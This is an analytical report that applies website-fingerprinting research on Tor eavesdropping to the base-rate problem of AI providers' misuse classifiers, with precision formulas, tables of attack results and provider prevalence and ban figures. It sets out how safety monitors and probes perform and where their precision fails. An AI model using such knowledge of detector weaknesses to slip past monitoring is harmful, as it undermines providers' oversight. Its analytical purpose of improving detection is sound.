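# Detecting rare misuse in AI traffic with few false alarms: methods from website fingerprinting

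## Rare events, accurate detectors and false alarms

Companies that offer large language models to the public run automated detectors over the traffic to find misuse, such as attempts to write malware or develop a biological weapon. Almost all of that traffic is harmless, and when misuse is rare enough, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Researchers in website fingerprinting, an older field, have faced the same problem. They study how well an eavesdropper can tell which web pages someone visits over an encrypted connection when only a few pages among billions are of interest.

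Suppose a provider receives 1 million messages, 10 of which are misuse, and its detector flags 99% of misuse and 1% of everything else. On average, the detector catches 9.9 of the 10 cases but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who reads every flagged message will see about 1,000 harmless messages for each case of misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | about 10 | about 0 | 10 |
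| Benign | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |
| All messages | about 10,010 | about 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, here 10 in 1 million, or 0.001%. A base rate needs a stated unit, because counting messages, conversations or accounts gives different shares for the same behaviour. Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of misuse that the detector flags, here 99%. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of benign messages that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here about 10 out of 10,010, or 0.1%.

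Recall and the FPR each use counts from only one row of the table, so a developer can measure them on a test set with any mix of misuse and benign traffic. Precision uses counts from a column, which combines the rows, so it changes with the proportion of misuse in the traffic even if the detector stays the same.

Concluding from "99% recall, 1% false positives" that a flagged message is probably misuse is the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare misuse is. In a million messages with 10 cases of misuse, raising recall to 100% would catch only 0.1 more cases on average. Cutting the false-positive rate a thousandfold, to 1 in 100,000, would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 10 true ones, so about half of the flags would be right. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading, because this detector scores 99% while one that never flagged anything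 would score 99.999%.

### Recognising pages through encryption

Encryption hides the content of a web page from anyone watching the connection, but the watcher can usually see which server the traffic goes to. Tor, an anonymity network with millions of daily users, hides the destination too. It sends traffic through a chain of relays, usually three, under several layers of encryption, so that no single relay reveals both the user and the site they are visiting.

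The eavesdropper in website fingerprinting sits between the user and the first relay. *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues, 2016) lists local system administrators, internet providers and anyone within range of a wireless signal as possible eavesdroppers. The operator of the first relay, which Tor calls the entry guard, is also a possible eavesdropper (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014, *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*). All of them know who the user is and want to know what the user is reading. Under the usual threat model, they only observe packets and do not change, drop or decrypt them.

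They can still observe the pattern of the traffic. A browser loads a page by sending requests and receiving text, images and scripts, and the amount and order of this traffic differ between pages. Tor cuts the data into cells of equal size, so individual packet sizes no longer give a clue to the page, but the number, order, direction and timing of the cells remain visible.

To exploit this, the attacker chooses pages to monitor, visits each many times through Tor, and trains a classifier on the recorded traffic. Wang's *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* used 100 monitored pages, each visited 200 times, and 80,000 other pages, each visited once.

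Researchers test such a classifier either with or without those other pages. In a closed-world test, the user visits only monitored pages, and the classifier must identify which one. The first attempt against Tor, in 2009, identified the right page about 3% of the time among 775 pages. By 2013 two groups had passed 90%, though on easier sets of 100 pages. In an open-world test, the user may visit any page, so the classifier must also recognise that most visits are to none of the monitored pages. A teaching post from Karlstad University explains that the attacker may train on some unmonitored pages but never on the ones that appear in the test. The open-world test is the only realistic one, and it is where false positives arise.

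A classifier may correctly detect that a user opened a monitored page but identify the wrong one. The Karlstad University post counts this as a false positive. Wang counts it separately, because the user did visit a sensitive page and because the number of such errors does not grow with the amount of harmless traffic. The choice can substantially change a published false positive rate (FPR). On one set of 9,000 unmonitored pages, Panchenko and colleagues report an FPR of 9.61% for their classifier if confusion among monitored pages counts, and 1.98% if it does not. This report uses FPR to mean only the share of benign events that a detector flags.

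### How the field met the base-rate fallacy

Researchers in intrusion detection, which searches computer logs for signs of a break-in, faced this problem first. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1 million log records a day and suffers two attacks a day. Each attack affects about 10 records, so about 20 of the million come from an intruder. Even a detector that caught all of them would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real.

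With a more believable recall of 70%, the share of alarms that are genuine falls only to 58%. The FPR has a much larger effect. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the installation would see 100 false alarms a day (Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each), and about 2% of alarms would be genuine, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The article presents these as assumed numbers for an imaginary site, but the argument depends mainly on attacks being rare. Axelsson expected them to make up an even smaller share of the logs over time, because faster computers would write more logs without attracting proportionally more attackers.

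Tor developer Mike Perry applied the same reasoning to website fingerprinting in *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, published by the Tor Project in 2013. Perry assumed a recall of 60%, an FPR of 0.5% and one page load in a thousand going to a target page, which would make about nine flags in ten wrong. If an attacker used a classifier with an FPR of 0.2%, typical of the literature at the time, to compile a list of suspects, the list would wrongly include 18% of users after each had loaded 100 different pages, and 86.5% after 1,000. Perry added that these errors come from the web pages themselves. If a harmless page resembles a target page, the classifier will mistake it every time anyone opens it.

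Tao Wang, who had written one of the attacks under criticism, answered in the comments with a different case, in which a government knows when a blog post was published and wants to know which of 1,000 people published it. A classifier with 95% recall and an FPR of 0.2%, applied to each person's traffic at that moment, would probably flag the real author and about two others. Perry conceded that a known time and a short list of suspects reduce the effect of false positives, but thought this "a very narrow case".

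The base rate in Wang's example is one in a thousand, the same as in Perry's. Part of the difference is the lower FPR. The rest is how the attacker intends to use the result, since a flag that is right one time in three is poor grounds for an arrest but still very useful for narrowing a list of suspects.

Perry had argued from assumed rates, which Juarez and colleagues measured a year later. Their classifier watched for four home pages (Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter) among some 35,000 sites. It had accuracy above 90%, recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.6%, which are good results by the usual standards. But if there were 30,000 pages and users visited them all equally often, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

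Users do not visit all pages equally often. In the browsing logs of 80 paid volunteers, the four home pages made up 3.5% of visits, and at that base rate precision rises to 53%. For four less popular pages, with 0.5% of visits, the same recall and FPR give a precision of about 13% (printed as 0.13% in the paper, apparently a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake). Precision therefore depends on which pages the attacker cares about, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. Juarez and colleagues suspected that a state would care about unpopular pages, such as an entry on a whistle-blower's blog.

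Panchenko and colleagues built a classifier that outperformed its predecessors and tested it on more than 300,000 pages, ten times the largest earlier collection. The share of monitored pages for which its precision exceeded 0.8 fell from more than 80% against a background of 1,000 unmonitored pages to 40% against about 112,000. Both figures overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the classifier had trained on 90% of the pages in the experiment and never had to tell a monitored page from others on the same site.

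In a further test with 100,000 background pages and a smaller training set, each of the 1,000 monitored pages had at least eight lookalikes. Whole websites were easier to recognise than single pages, and precision for them fell less as the background grew. The paper concludes that the attack on single pages cannot reliably convict a user, though it may narrow a set of suspects. Wang and Perry had reached similar conclusions.

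Wang later defined r-precision, a version of precision whose formula includes the rarity of sensitive visits, and tested rules that discard doubtful flags. This work is the main reason to look to website fingerprinting for methods as well as warnings.

### What a misuse classifier reads and what a flag sets off

A misuse classifier at an AI provider does the same kind of sorting on much richer data. The simplest version reads the user's prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes checks that run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Other classifiers judge the whole exchange, both request and reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens all exchanges with a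 lightweight classifier and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation.

A third kind of material is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise misuse in them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model produces the activations anyway, so a probe costs very little to run, whereas having a second, comparably capable language model read all the traffic could double the cost. Google has since put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, alongside the model's own refusals and a layer of offline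 detection.

A probe scores each request, and the provider flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also more innocent requests. The threshold and the resulting recall and FPR make up the classifier's operating point.

The mildest visible consequence of a flag is a change of model. When a classifier on Fable 5 raises a flag, the system by default sends the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models and tells the user. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses instead. For API customers, the response stops unless they have set up a fallback. In the two-stage system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a flag from the first classifier only triggers the second and has no visible effect itself.

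Other responses affect the person who made the request. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag a ChatGPT account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions.

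In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected an account that broke its usage policy, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the user but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would now refer such an account to the police under its revised criteria.

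The detector correctly flagged the account for violating the policy, but that didn't show that its owner was about to attack anyone. Attacks are far rarer than violations, since presumably most people who break a chatbot's rules on violence never hurt anybody. The same flags can therefore be precise enough to justify bans but far too imprecise to justify calling the police.

Whether a flag is correct also depends on what the provider meant the classifier to detect. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and a retrained classifier later cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The new version still flags dual-use work such as virology and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely benign. When a vaccine researcher's request triggers a fallback, the classifier has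 correctly detected dual-use biology but raised a false alarm about misuse. Dual-use questions must be much more common than attempts to build a weapon, so the classifier's precision on one is a poor guide to its precision on the other.

### Two open worlds

A fingerprinting attacker and an AI provider both look for a few known kinds of event in traffic that consists mostly of other things, and neither can collect examples of everything else people might do. The attacker can mistake a harmless page for a monitored one that loads similarly, and the provider can mistake hard negatives, which are benign requests that closely resemble misuse, for the real thing. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful prompts there read much like the everyday work of people who defend computer systems.

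The provider can examine the words, the surrounding conversation and the model's activations, while the eavesdropper sees only the pattern of packets. This extra information should allow a lower FPR, although content does not always reveal intent. A defender and an attacker may send the same question about the same software flaw. The provider also decides how to respond to a flag. It can send a doubtful request to a weaker model and let the conversation continue, whereas an eavesdropper who wants to name the reader of a forbidden page needs to be right about that person.

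## Computing precision at the real base rate

Reporting Wang's r-precision requires choosing a value for r, the number of harmless page visits for each sensitive one. Juarez and colleagues had already made an equivalent calculation with Bayes' theorem. Wang's formula also has a separate term for what Wang calls wrong positives, which are flags that name the wrong monitored page.

### From test counts to rates

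*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam et al., 2018) introduced a neural-network attack of the same name. Wang ran the attack on 20,000 visits to monitored pages and 80,000 visits to other pages. It named the right page in 94% of the monitored visits and flagged 0.5% of the visits to other pages. Wang's precision figures imply that it also named the wrong monitored page in about 5% of the monitored visits. These rates give 18,800 true positives, about 1,000 wrong positives and 400 false positives.

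Earlier papers that reported precision calculated it directly from counts like these. Here that would give 18,800 correct flags out of 20,200, or 93%. Wang visited each monitored page 200 times. With 20 visits to each, the same classifier would produce about 1,880 true positives, 100 wrong positives and still 400 false positives, for a precision of 79%. The figure therefore depends on how often the researcher visited the monitored pages, which is unrelated to how often a real user opens a sensitive page.

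Dividing each count by the number of visits that could have produced it removes this dependence:

- TPR (the true positive rate, or recall) = true positives / monitored visits
- WPR (the wrong positive rate) = wrong positives / monitored visits
- FPR = false positives / unmonitored visits

Now suppose that real users make P sensitive visits and N harmless ones. On average the classifier will produce TPR × P true positives, WPR × P wrong positives and FPR × N false positives, so

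precision = (TPR × P) / (TPR × P + WPR × P + FPR × N)

Dividing the top and bottom by P, and writing r for N / P, gives r-precision:

precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

With r = 1,000, Deep Fingerprinting produces on average 0.94 true positives, 0.05 wrong positives and 5 false positives for each sensitive visit, so about 16% of its flags are correct.

Only the FPR is multiplied by r, because only false positives come from harmless visits. A thousand more harmless visits give the classifier a thousand more chances to raise a false positive, but no more chances to mistake one sensitive page for another. Wrong positives therefore noticeably affect precision only when sensitive visits are common. For Deep Fingerprinting, there are ten wrong positives for each false positive at r = 1, but a hundred false positives for each wrong positive at r = 1,000.

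Some earlier papers counted both as false positives, which would raise the apparent FPR in the example from 0.5% to 1.75% (1,400 out of 80,000). Multiplying this rate by 1,000 would lower the calculated precision from 16% to 5%.

The base rate is 1 / (1 + r), so r = 1,000 means that one visit in 1,001 is sensitive. Here r covers all the monitored pages together. If an attacker monitors 100 pages and a user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of visiting each, r is about 1,000. If the attacker cared about only one of the pages, r would be about 100,000, but the attacker could also ignore false positives for the other 99. If the false positives are spread evenly over the pages, the two changes cancel and precision stays the same.

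The one weak step in the derivation is using rates from a test to estimate the rates in real traffic. This works only if the harmless pages in the test are about as easy to mistake for sensitive ones as the harmless pages people actually open.

### What the correction did to published attacks

Wang tested seven published attacks in this way. Each classifier assigned every visit to one of the 100 monitored pages or to a 101st class for all other pages.

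| Attack (Wang's label) | What it compares | Precision at r = 20 | Precision at r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-XCor | Packet timings and lengths | 0.068 | 0.0007 |
| Pa-SVM | Features of the packet sequence | 0.51 | 0.022 |
| Ha-kFP | Sequence features, with 1,000 decision trees | 0.53 | 0.024 |
| Ca-OSAD | Edit distance between sequences | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Wa-kNN | Sequence features of the most similar examples | 0.615 | 0.032 |
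| Pa-CUMUL | Running totals of packet sizes | 0.701 | 0.047 |
| Si-DF (Deep Fingerprinting) | Raw traffic, with a neural network | 0.86 | 0.143 |

At r = 20, where about 5% of visits are sensitive, most of the attacks are right more often than not. At r = 1,000 the best of them is wrong about six times in seven, and the other six are wrong at least 95% of the time. (Wang gives a margin of 0.04 either way on the 0.143, which covers the 0.16 that the rounded rates produce.)

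Wang notes that the usual calculation would have given Deep Fingerprinting a precision of 0.995. This is 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.005), the value at r = 1 without wrong positives. Including wrong positives would lower it to about 0.945, and the remaining drop to 0.143 comes entirely from the change in r.

*Deep Fingerprinting* reports precision and recall to avoid the base-rate fallacy. It tested its attack on 9,500 visits to monitored sites and 20,000 to other sites, and found a precision of 0.99 with a recall of 0.94. But r, the ratio of other visits to monitored ones, was only 2.1 in that test. At another threshold, the attack had a recall of 0.957 and an FPR of 0.7%. With those rates and r = 1,000, precision would be about 0.12, even though the paper counted any flag on a monitored visit as correct, whichever site it named.

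Two of the older attacks tried to limit false positives by accepting a page only if all of the k most similar training examples came from it. Wang tested this rule on Ha-kFP with k up to 15, and precision at r = 1,000 reached only 0.04.

The exact values for individual attacks are less reliable than the overall drop in precision. Wang had already tested the six older attacks on different recordings in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018). Their precision at r = 1,000 was also low, at most 0.036, but Pa-CUMUL scored 0.005, about a tenth of its later result. The training set for Pa-CUMUL was much smaller in the 2018 test, which may explain part of the gap.

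More recent work reports high precision against real Tor traffic, but at a much lower r. For *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) ran a Tor entry relay and used its users' traffic as the unmonitored class, without identifying the users or their destinations. When the training and test visits to monitored pages were made from different countries, Deep Fingerprinting reached a precision of 0.987 at r = 1 and 0.956 at r = 10, with a recall of 0.922.

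Those two values imply an FPR of about 0.34% and a WPR of about 0.9%. With these rates and r = 1,000, the formula gives a precision of about 0.21. A stricter threshold would give higher precision, since Shadbeh and colleagues chose theirs to balance precision and recall at r = 10. They chose that ratio because it separates good attacks from each other better than r = 1 does, and they describe a rapid drop at r = 1,000.

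### Does a larger world make precision worse?

Panchenko and colleagues found that precision fell as they added unmonitored pages, and concluded that the attack would not scale to the whole web. Wang disagrees because they were also raising r. Panchenko's team kept the number of monitored visits the same while the background grew from 1,000 pages to about 112,000, which multiplied r by 112. If a classifier's error rates stay the same, that increase lowers precision from 0.8 to about 0.03, whatever the added pages look like.

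According to Wang, the number of pages in the world does not itself affect the FPR. The FPR is an average over harmless visits, so testing on more pages of the same sort gives a better estimate of it without raising it. Having few harmless pages in the test doesn't help a classifier that has never seen any of them. Wang therefore kept training and test pages separate and also removed pages with similar domain names.

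To support the argument, Wang added a rule for rejecting doubtful flags to Wa-kNN and increased the number of unmonitored pages from 100 to 80,000, calculating precision at r = 20 throughout. Precision rose from 0.28 to 0.93. However, nine-tenths of the added pages went into the training set each time, so the classifier was also trained on more examples of harmless traffic.

The 2018 paper isolates that effect by keeping the test set fixed and raising only the number of unmonitored training pages, from 100 to 5,000. Precision at r = 10 rose again for both attacks that Wang tried, though unevenly. Both experiments show that training on more unmonitored pages improves precision. Neither kept the training set fixed while increasing the number of unmonitored pages tested, which would have been the direct test, so that part of the claim rests on the argument about averages.

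The argument is sound but incomplete. It fits the finding by Panchenko and colleagues that every monitored page had at least eight lookalikes. An FPR of 0.008% per page produces eight lookalikes in 100,000 pages and would produce 80 in a million. The number of lookalikes grows with the web, but precision depends on how often people open them compared with the sensitive page, and people don't visit a whistle-blower's blog half as often because the web has doubled in size.

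Precision does depend on how closely the added pages resemble the monitored ones. When Wang monitored 100 sensitive Wikipedia articles against a background of 10,000 other Wikipedia articles, Ha-kFP's precision at r = 20 was 0.09. It was 0.53 on the main data set, where the background was larger but much less similar to the monitored pages.

So growth in traffic does not in itself make an AI provider's flags less trustworthy. If the number of users doubles and the mix of requests stays the same, the provider gets twice as many false alarms, but precision doesn't change. If the new users misuse the service less often than the old ones, r rises and precision falls. If they bring a new kind of harmless request that resembles misuse, the FPR goes up.

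### The false positive rates that AI traffic demands

A misuse classifier often has only one question to answer, whether an item is misuse or not, and then the WPR is zero. (Where a provider runs separate classifiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, a cyberattack flagged as biology is a wrong positive. It should not be multiplied by r either.) Without wrong positives, the formula can be turned round to give the FPR that a chosen precision requires:

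FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / (precision × r)

With a recall of 0.9, the highest tolerable FPRs are:

| Harmless items per case of misuse (r) | For precision 0.1 | For precision 0.5 | For precision 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81% (1 in 123) | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 100,000 | 0.0081% (1 in 12,300) | 0.0009% (1 in 111,000) | 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) |
| 10 million | 0.000081% (1 in 1.2 million) | 0.000009% (1 in 11 million) | 0.000001% (1 in 100 million) |

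The table covers a wide range of r values because r depends on the kind of misuse and on what the provider counts. In every row, cutting false alarms from nine per true alarm to one per nine true alarms requires an FPR 81 times lower.

Researchers who test safety classifiers tend to treat 1% as a strict FPR. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) states that deployment demands rates "often below 1%", and compares classifiers at exactly 1%, which is already above the most lenient entry in the table. At that rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40% of unsafe text when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. If one item in 1,001 were unsafe, about 4% of its flags would be correct when it answered directly, and about 1.4% when it reasoned first. At r = 100,000, only about one in 2,500 flags would be correct even when it answered directly.

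A detector can always lower its FPR by flagging less, so a low FPR is not enough by itself. Wang points out that discarding flags at random lowers the FPR as far as anyone likes, but it lowers recall by the same factor and so leaves precision unchanged. With no wrong positives, precision depends only on r and the ratio of TPR to FPR, and it reaches one half when that ratio equals r. At r = 100,000, a detector must be 100,000 times as likely to flag a case of misuse as a harmless item for half its flags to be correct.

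The same ratio determines how detectors rank by precision, so their ranking does not change with the base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, makes this point about its own rankings. A tool that ranks first on a test set full of bad references will also rank first where they are rare, but it may still be useless there. If 2% of references were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad references, but less than 3% of their flags would be right. The base rates in the table above are all far lower than 2%.

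### What an outsider can work out from a flag rate

Providers rarely publish the recall and FPR of their classifiers on live traffic, but they sometimes publish a flag rate, the share of all traffic that a system flags. Together with an assumed base rate, this is enough to put a ceiling on precision. The correct flags are the cases of misuse that the detector caught, so as a share of all traffic they come to recall × base rate. Dividing by the flag rate gives

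precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

Recall cannot be more than 1, and so precision cannot be more than the base rate divided by the flag rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's two-stage system flags 0.05% of production traffic. If, purely for illustration, 1 query in 100,000 is misuse of the kind the system looks for, a million queries contain 10 cases of misuse and produce 500 flags. At most 10 of those flags, or 2%, can be correct. For the earlier version, which flagged 0.38%, the maximum would be about 0.3%.

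The same calculation can give the minimum base rate that a given precision implies. If 0.05% of queries are flagged and at least half of the flags are correct, then at least 0.025% of queries, or 1 in 4,000, must be misuse.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary written for a wider audience, describes the same 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Strictly, that would be an FPR, which counts only harmless traffic. The FPR and the flag rate are nearly equal when misuse is very rare, because almost everything the system flags is then harmless. At a misuse rate of 1 in 100,000, the FPR would be between 0.049% and 0.05%. If the misuse rate were 1 in 4,000 and the system caught all of it, the FPR would be half the flag rate.

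The ceiling holds only if the flag rate and the base rate use the same unit. A flag rate per query can't be combined with a base rate per account, because one determined attacker may send hundreds of queries. The ceiling also depends on what is being detected. At the same flag rate, it is much higher for dual-use biology than for attempts to build a weapon.

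## Estimating how rare misuse is

Calculating r-precision requires a value for r, which depends first of all on what the provider counts. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million active accounts in a week, and each account has five conversations of ten messages. A hundred of these accounts try to write malware, each in two conversations, with three malicious messages per conversation.

| Unit | Total | Misuse | Base rate | r |
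|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| Conversations | 5 million | 200 | 0.004% | about 25,000 |
| Messages | 50 million | 600 | 0.0012% | about 83,000 |

To get from one of these base rates to another, the provider needs to know how active the misusers are compared with everyone else:

base rate per message = base rate per account × (malicious messages per misusing account / messages per average account)

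In this example, the rate per message is 0.01% × 6 / 50, or 0.0012%. The rate per message can also be higher than the rate per account. If one of the hundred misusing accounts runs a script that sends 500,000 malicious messages in the week, about 1% of all messages are misuse, while the rate per account is still 0.01%. A detector that caught only the script would have excellent recall per message but would find only one of the hundred misusers.

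Rates per account also depend on the period measured. If a service has the same million accounts all year, and a different hundred misuse it each week, the rate is 0.01% for a week and 0.52% for the year.

Some misuse can't sensibly be counted per message. OpenAI warns that signs of self-harm or harm to others can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A reviewer who read these messages one at a time might flag none of them.

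### Four browser histories

Wang estimated r for web pages by having volunteers, all acquaintances, run a small program that read their Firefox or Chrome history and counted visits to two lists of 100 pages. One list held the most popular pages on the web. The other held popular pages, mostly file-sharing and streaming sites, that were banned in countries including the UK, India and Russia. Wang left out pages banned in China because the participants would not have thought of them as sensitive.

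The estimate also depended on the unit counted. Someone already logged in to a social network may open ten profiles without passing through the home page. Tor Browser forgets logins between sessions, so its users generally have to start from the home page each time. Wang therefore counted in two ways. The "Site" count includes every page view on a listed site, so the ten profiles count as ten visits. The "Session" count includes each listed site once per session, and a session ends after five minutes without activity. Wang considers the "Session" count more realistic for Tor.

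| Pages in the history | r for top pages (Site) | r for top pages (Session) | r for sensitive pages (Site) | r for sensitive pages (Session) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127,095 | 6 | 15 | 281 | 1,896 |
| 54,338 | 10 | 33 | 2,089 | 54,338 |
| 116,566 | 5 | 14 | 485 | 2,534 |
| 13,161 | 20 | 20 | 258 | 274 |

For the top pages, r was roughly 10 to 30, and for the sensitive pages it ranged from several hundred to several thousand. Wang's two standard test settings, r = 20 and r = 1,000, represent these two cases.

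For the first volunteer, the two ways of counting sensitive visits give values of r that differ by a factor of nearly seven. With the error rates Wang measured for Deep Fingerprinting, about 39% of its flags would be correct at r = 281 and about 9% at r = 1,896.

The value of 54,338 equals the number of pages in that history because the program found only one session with a sensitive visit. The Site count implies about 26 page views, evidently all in that session. One more such session would have halved r. The four histories together contain about 160 sensitive sessions among 311,000 pages, which gives a pooled r of roughly 1,900 that the outlier hardly affects. But these four people knew what the program would count and were not using Tor. Wang could not get histories from Tor users, who may well visit sensitive pages more often.

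Wang could get the base rate from a list of addresses. An AI provider may have a full record of every conversation, but no labels showing which ones are misuse.

### What providers have published

The most detailed prevalence figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. They concern people in distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
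|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (1 in 670) | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (1 in 670) | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) |

The rate per user is three to seven times the rate per message. For psychosis and mania, the ratio implies that affected users sent, on average, about one worrying message for every seven messages of any kind sent by the average user. The same calculation does not work for suicide, because the rate per user includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate per message also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

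None of this is misuse, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many people ask for help with malware or weapons. They do show how hard it is to measure rare events. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that with events this rare "even small differences in how we measure them" can greatly affect the result. The post does not give the detector's recall or FPR. An FPR of 1 in 10,000 messages would produce the whole 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania even if no user had shown any sign of either.

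Anthropic's regular figures measure enforcement. Its Transparency Hub, a public page on its policies and practices, reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). A later edition reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The campaign site No AI Lockout repeats a company figure of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

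Misuse probably did not become eight times as common within six months. Claude may have gained users, the detectors may have improved, and one person can open many accounts. The grounds for a ban also seem to have widened. The two 2025 editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy, whereas the 2026 edition also lists the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country can presumably lose the account without asking Claude for anything harmful. Estimating a base rate from the bans would require the number of accounts, the reasons for the bans, and a rough estimate of how many misusers Anthropic missed.

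Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, which is 3.3% of the appeals and about 0.1% of the bans. These figures aren't enough to determine how many bans were mistaken. The share of mistaken bans would be 0.1% only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. The 3.3% figure would apply to all bans only if users who appealed were no more likely to be innocent than those who did not.

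OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The count depends heavily on the company's criteria, which have changed since it banned the account in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Outsiders can do little to supply the missing baseline, since OpenAI says companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers.

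### Labelling a sample

A provider can estimate its base rate of misuse by having people label a random sample of messages. If 1 message in 100,000 is misuse, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A sample of a million would contain ten cases on average, and the estimate would still typically be off by about a third. At one minute per message, labelling that sample would take one person eight years of full-time work.

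Labellers also produce false positives. If they wrongly mark 1 benign message in 10,000 as misuse, a million labels will include about 100 false cases beside the ten real ones. Experts disagree about sensitive material. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT had responded well to people in distress. Labellers of misuse might do better, because the clinicians were rating the model's responses rather than the users, and many of the conversations were chosen to be hard. A random sample produces few positive labels, so a provider can have several people check each one.

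The provider can find more misuse with fewer labels by sampling more heavily from messages that a classifier scores highly. Misuse then makes up a much larger share of the labelled sample than of all traffic, but the provider can correct for this if it knows each message's chance of selection. It weights each message by the inverse of that chance, so a message with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. Adding up the weights of the misuse cases in the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the total number in the traffic, provided every message had some chance of selection.

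In an invented example, a provider divides 10 million messages into three bands by score:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Each label stands for | Misuse found | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Middle | 990,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 19,900 | | 63 | 900 |

The estimated base rate is 900 in 10 million, or 0.009%. Without the weights, dividing the 63 cases by the 19,900 labels would have given 0.32%, 35 times too high. A purely random sample of the same size would have contained about two cases.

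The estimate is least reliable in the low band, where finding a single case would have added 1,000 to the total and more than doubled it. If the band held 1,000 cases, a sample of 9,000 would miss them all 37% of the time. Weighted sampling gives a good count of the misuse that the classifier partly recognises, but much less information about the rest. Moving labels from the high band to the low one would reduce this uncertainty, but slowly.

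OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* presents LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), a method for finding such valuable examples for use in safety evaluations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. LASER combines logistic classifiers, which are simple models that can score embeddings with very little compute, with reasoning models, which are slower and more capable. Judging by its name, LASER probably runs in a loop in which the reasoning model labels a batch of conversations, the classifier is trained on those labels, and its scores are used to choose the next batch.

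LASER's stated purpose is to make evaluation more efficient, which is different from measuring prevalence. A search that finds 500 rare conversations does not show whether the traffic contains 600 or 60,000. To estimate the total, OpenAI would also have to record each conversation's chance of being sampled and keep sampling some from the regions that the classifier labels uninteresting.

A search can miss cases that don't produce the signal it relies on. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to find an AI model's own misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. This makes sense for faults that annoy users, but it would probably work badly for misuse, because a user who asks for malware and gets a working version has no reason to complain.

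### Correcting a flag rate

A provider already knows its flag rate, and it may be tempting to calculate the base rate from that without labelling live traffic. Every flag is either a caught case of misuse or a false alarm, so

flag rate = recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

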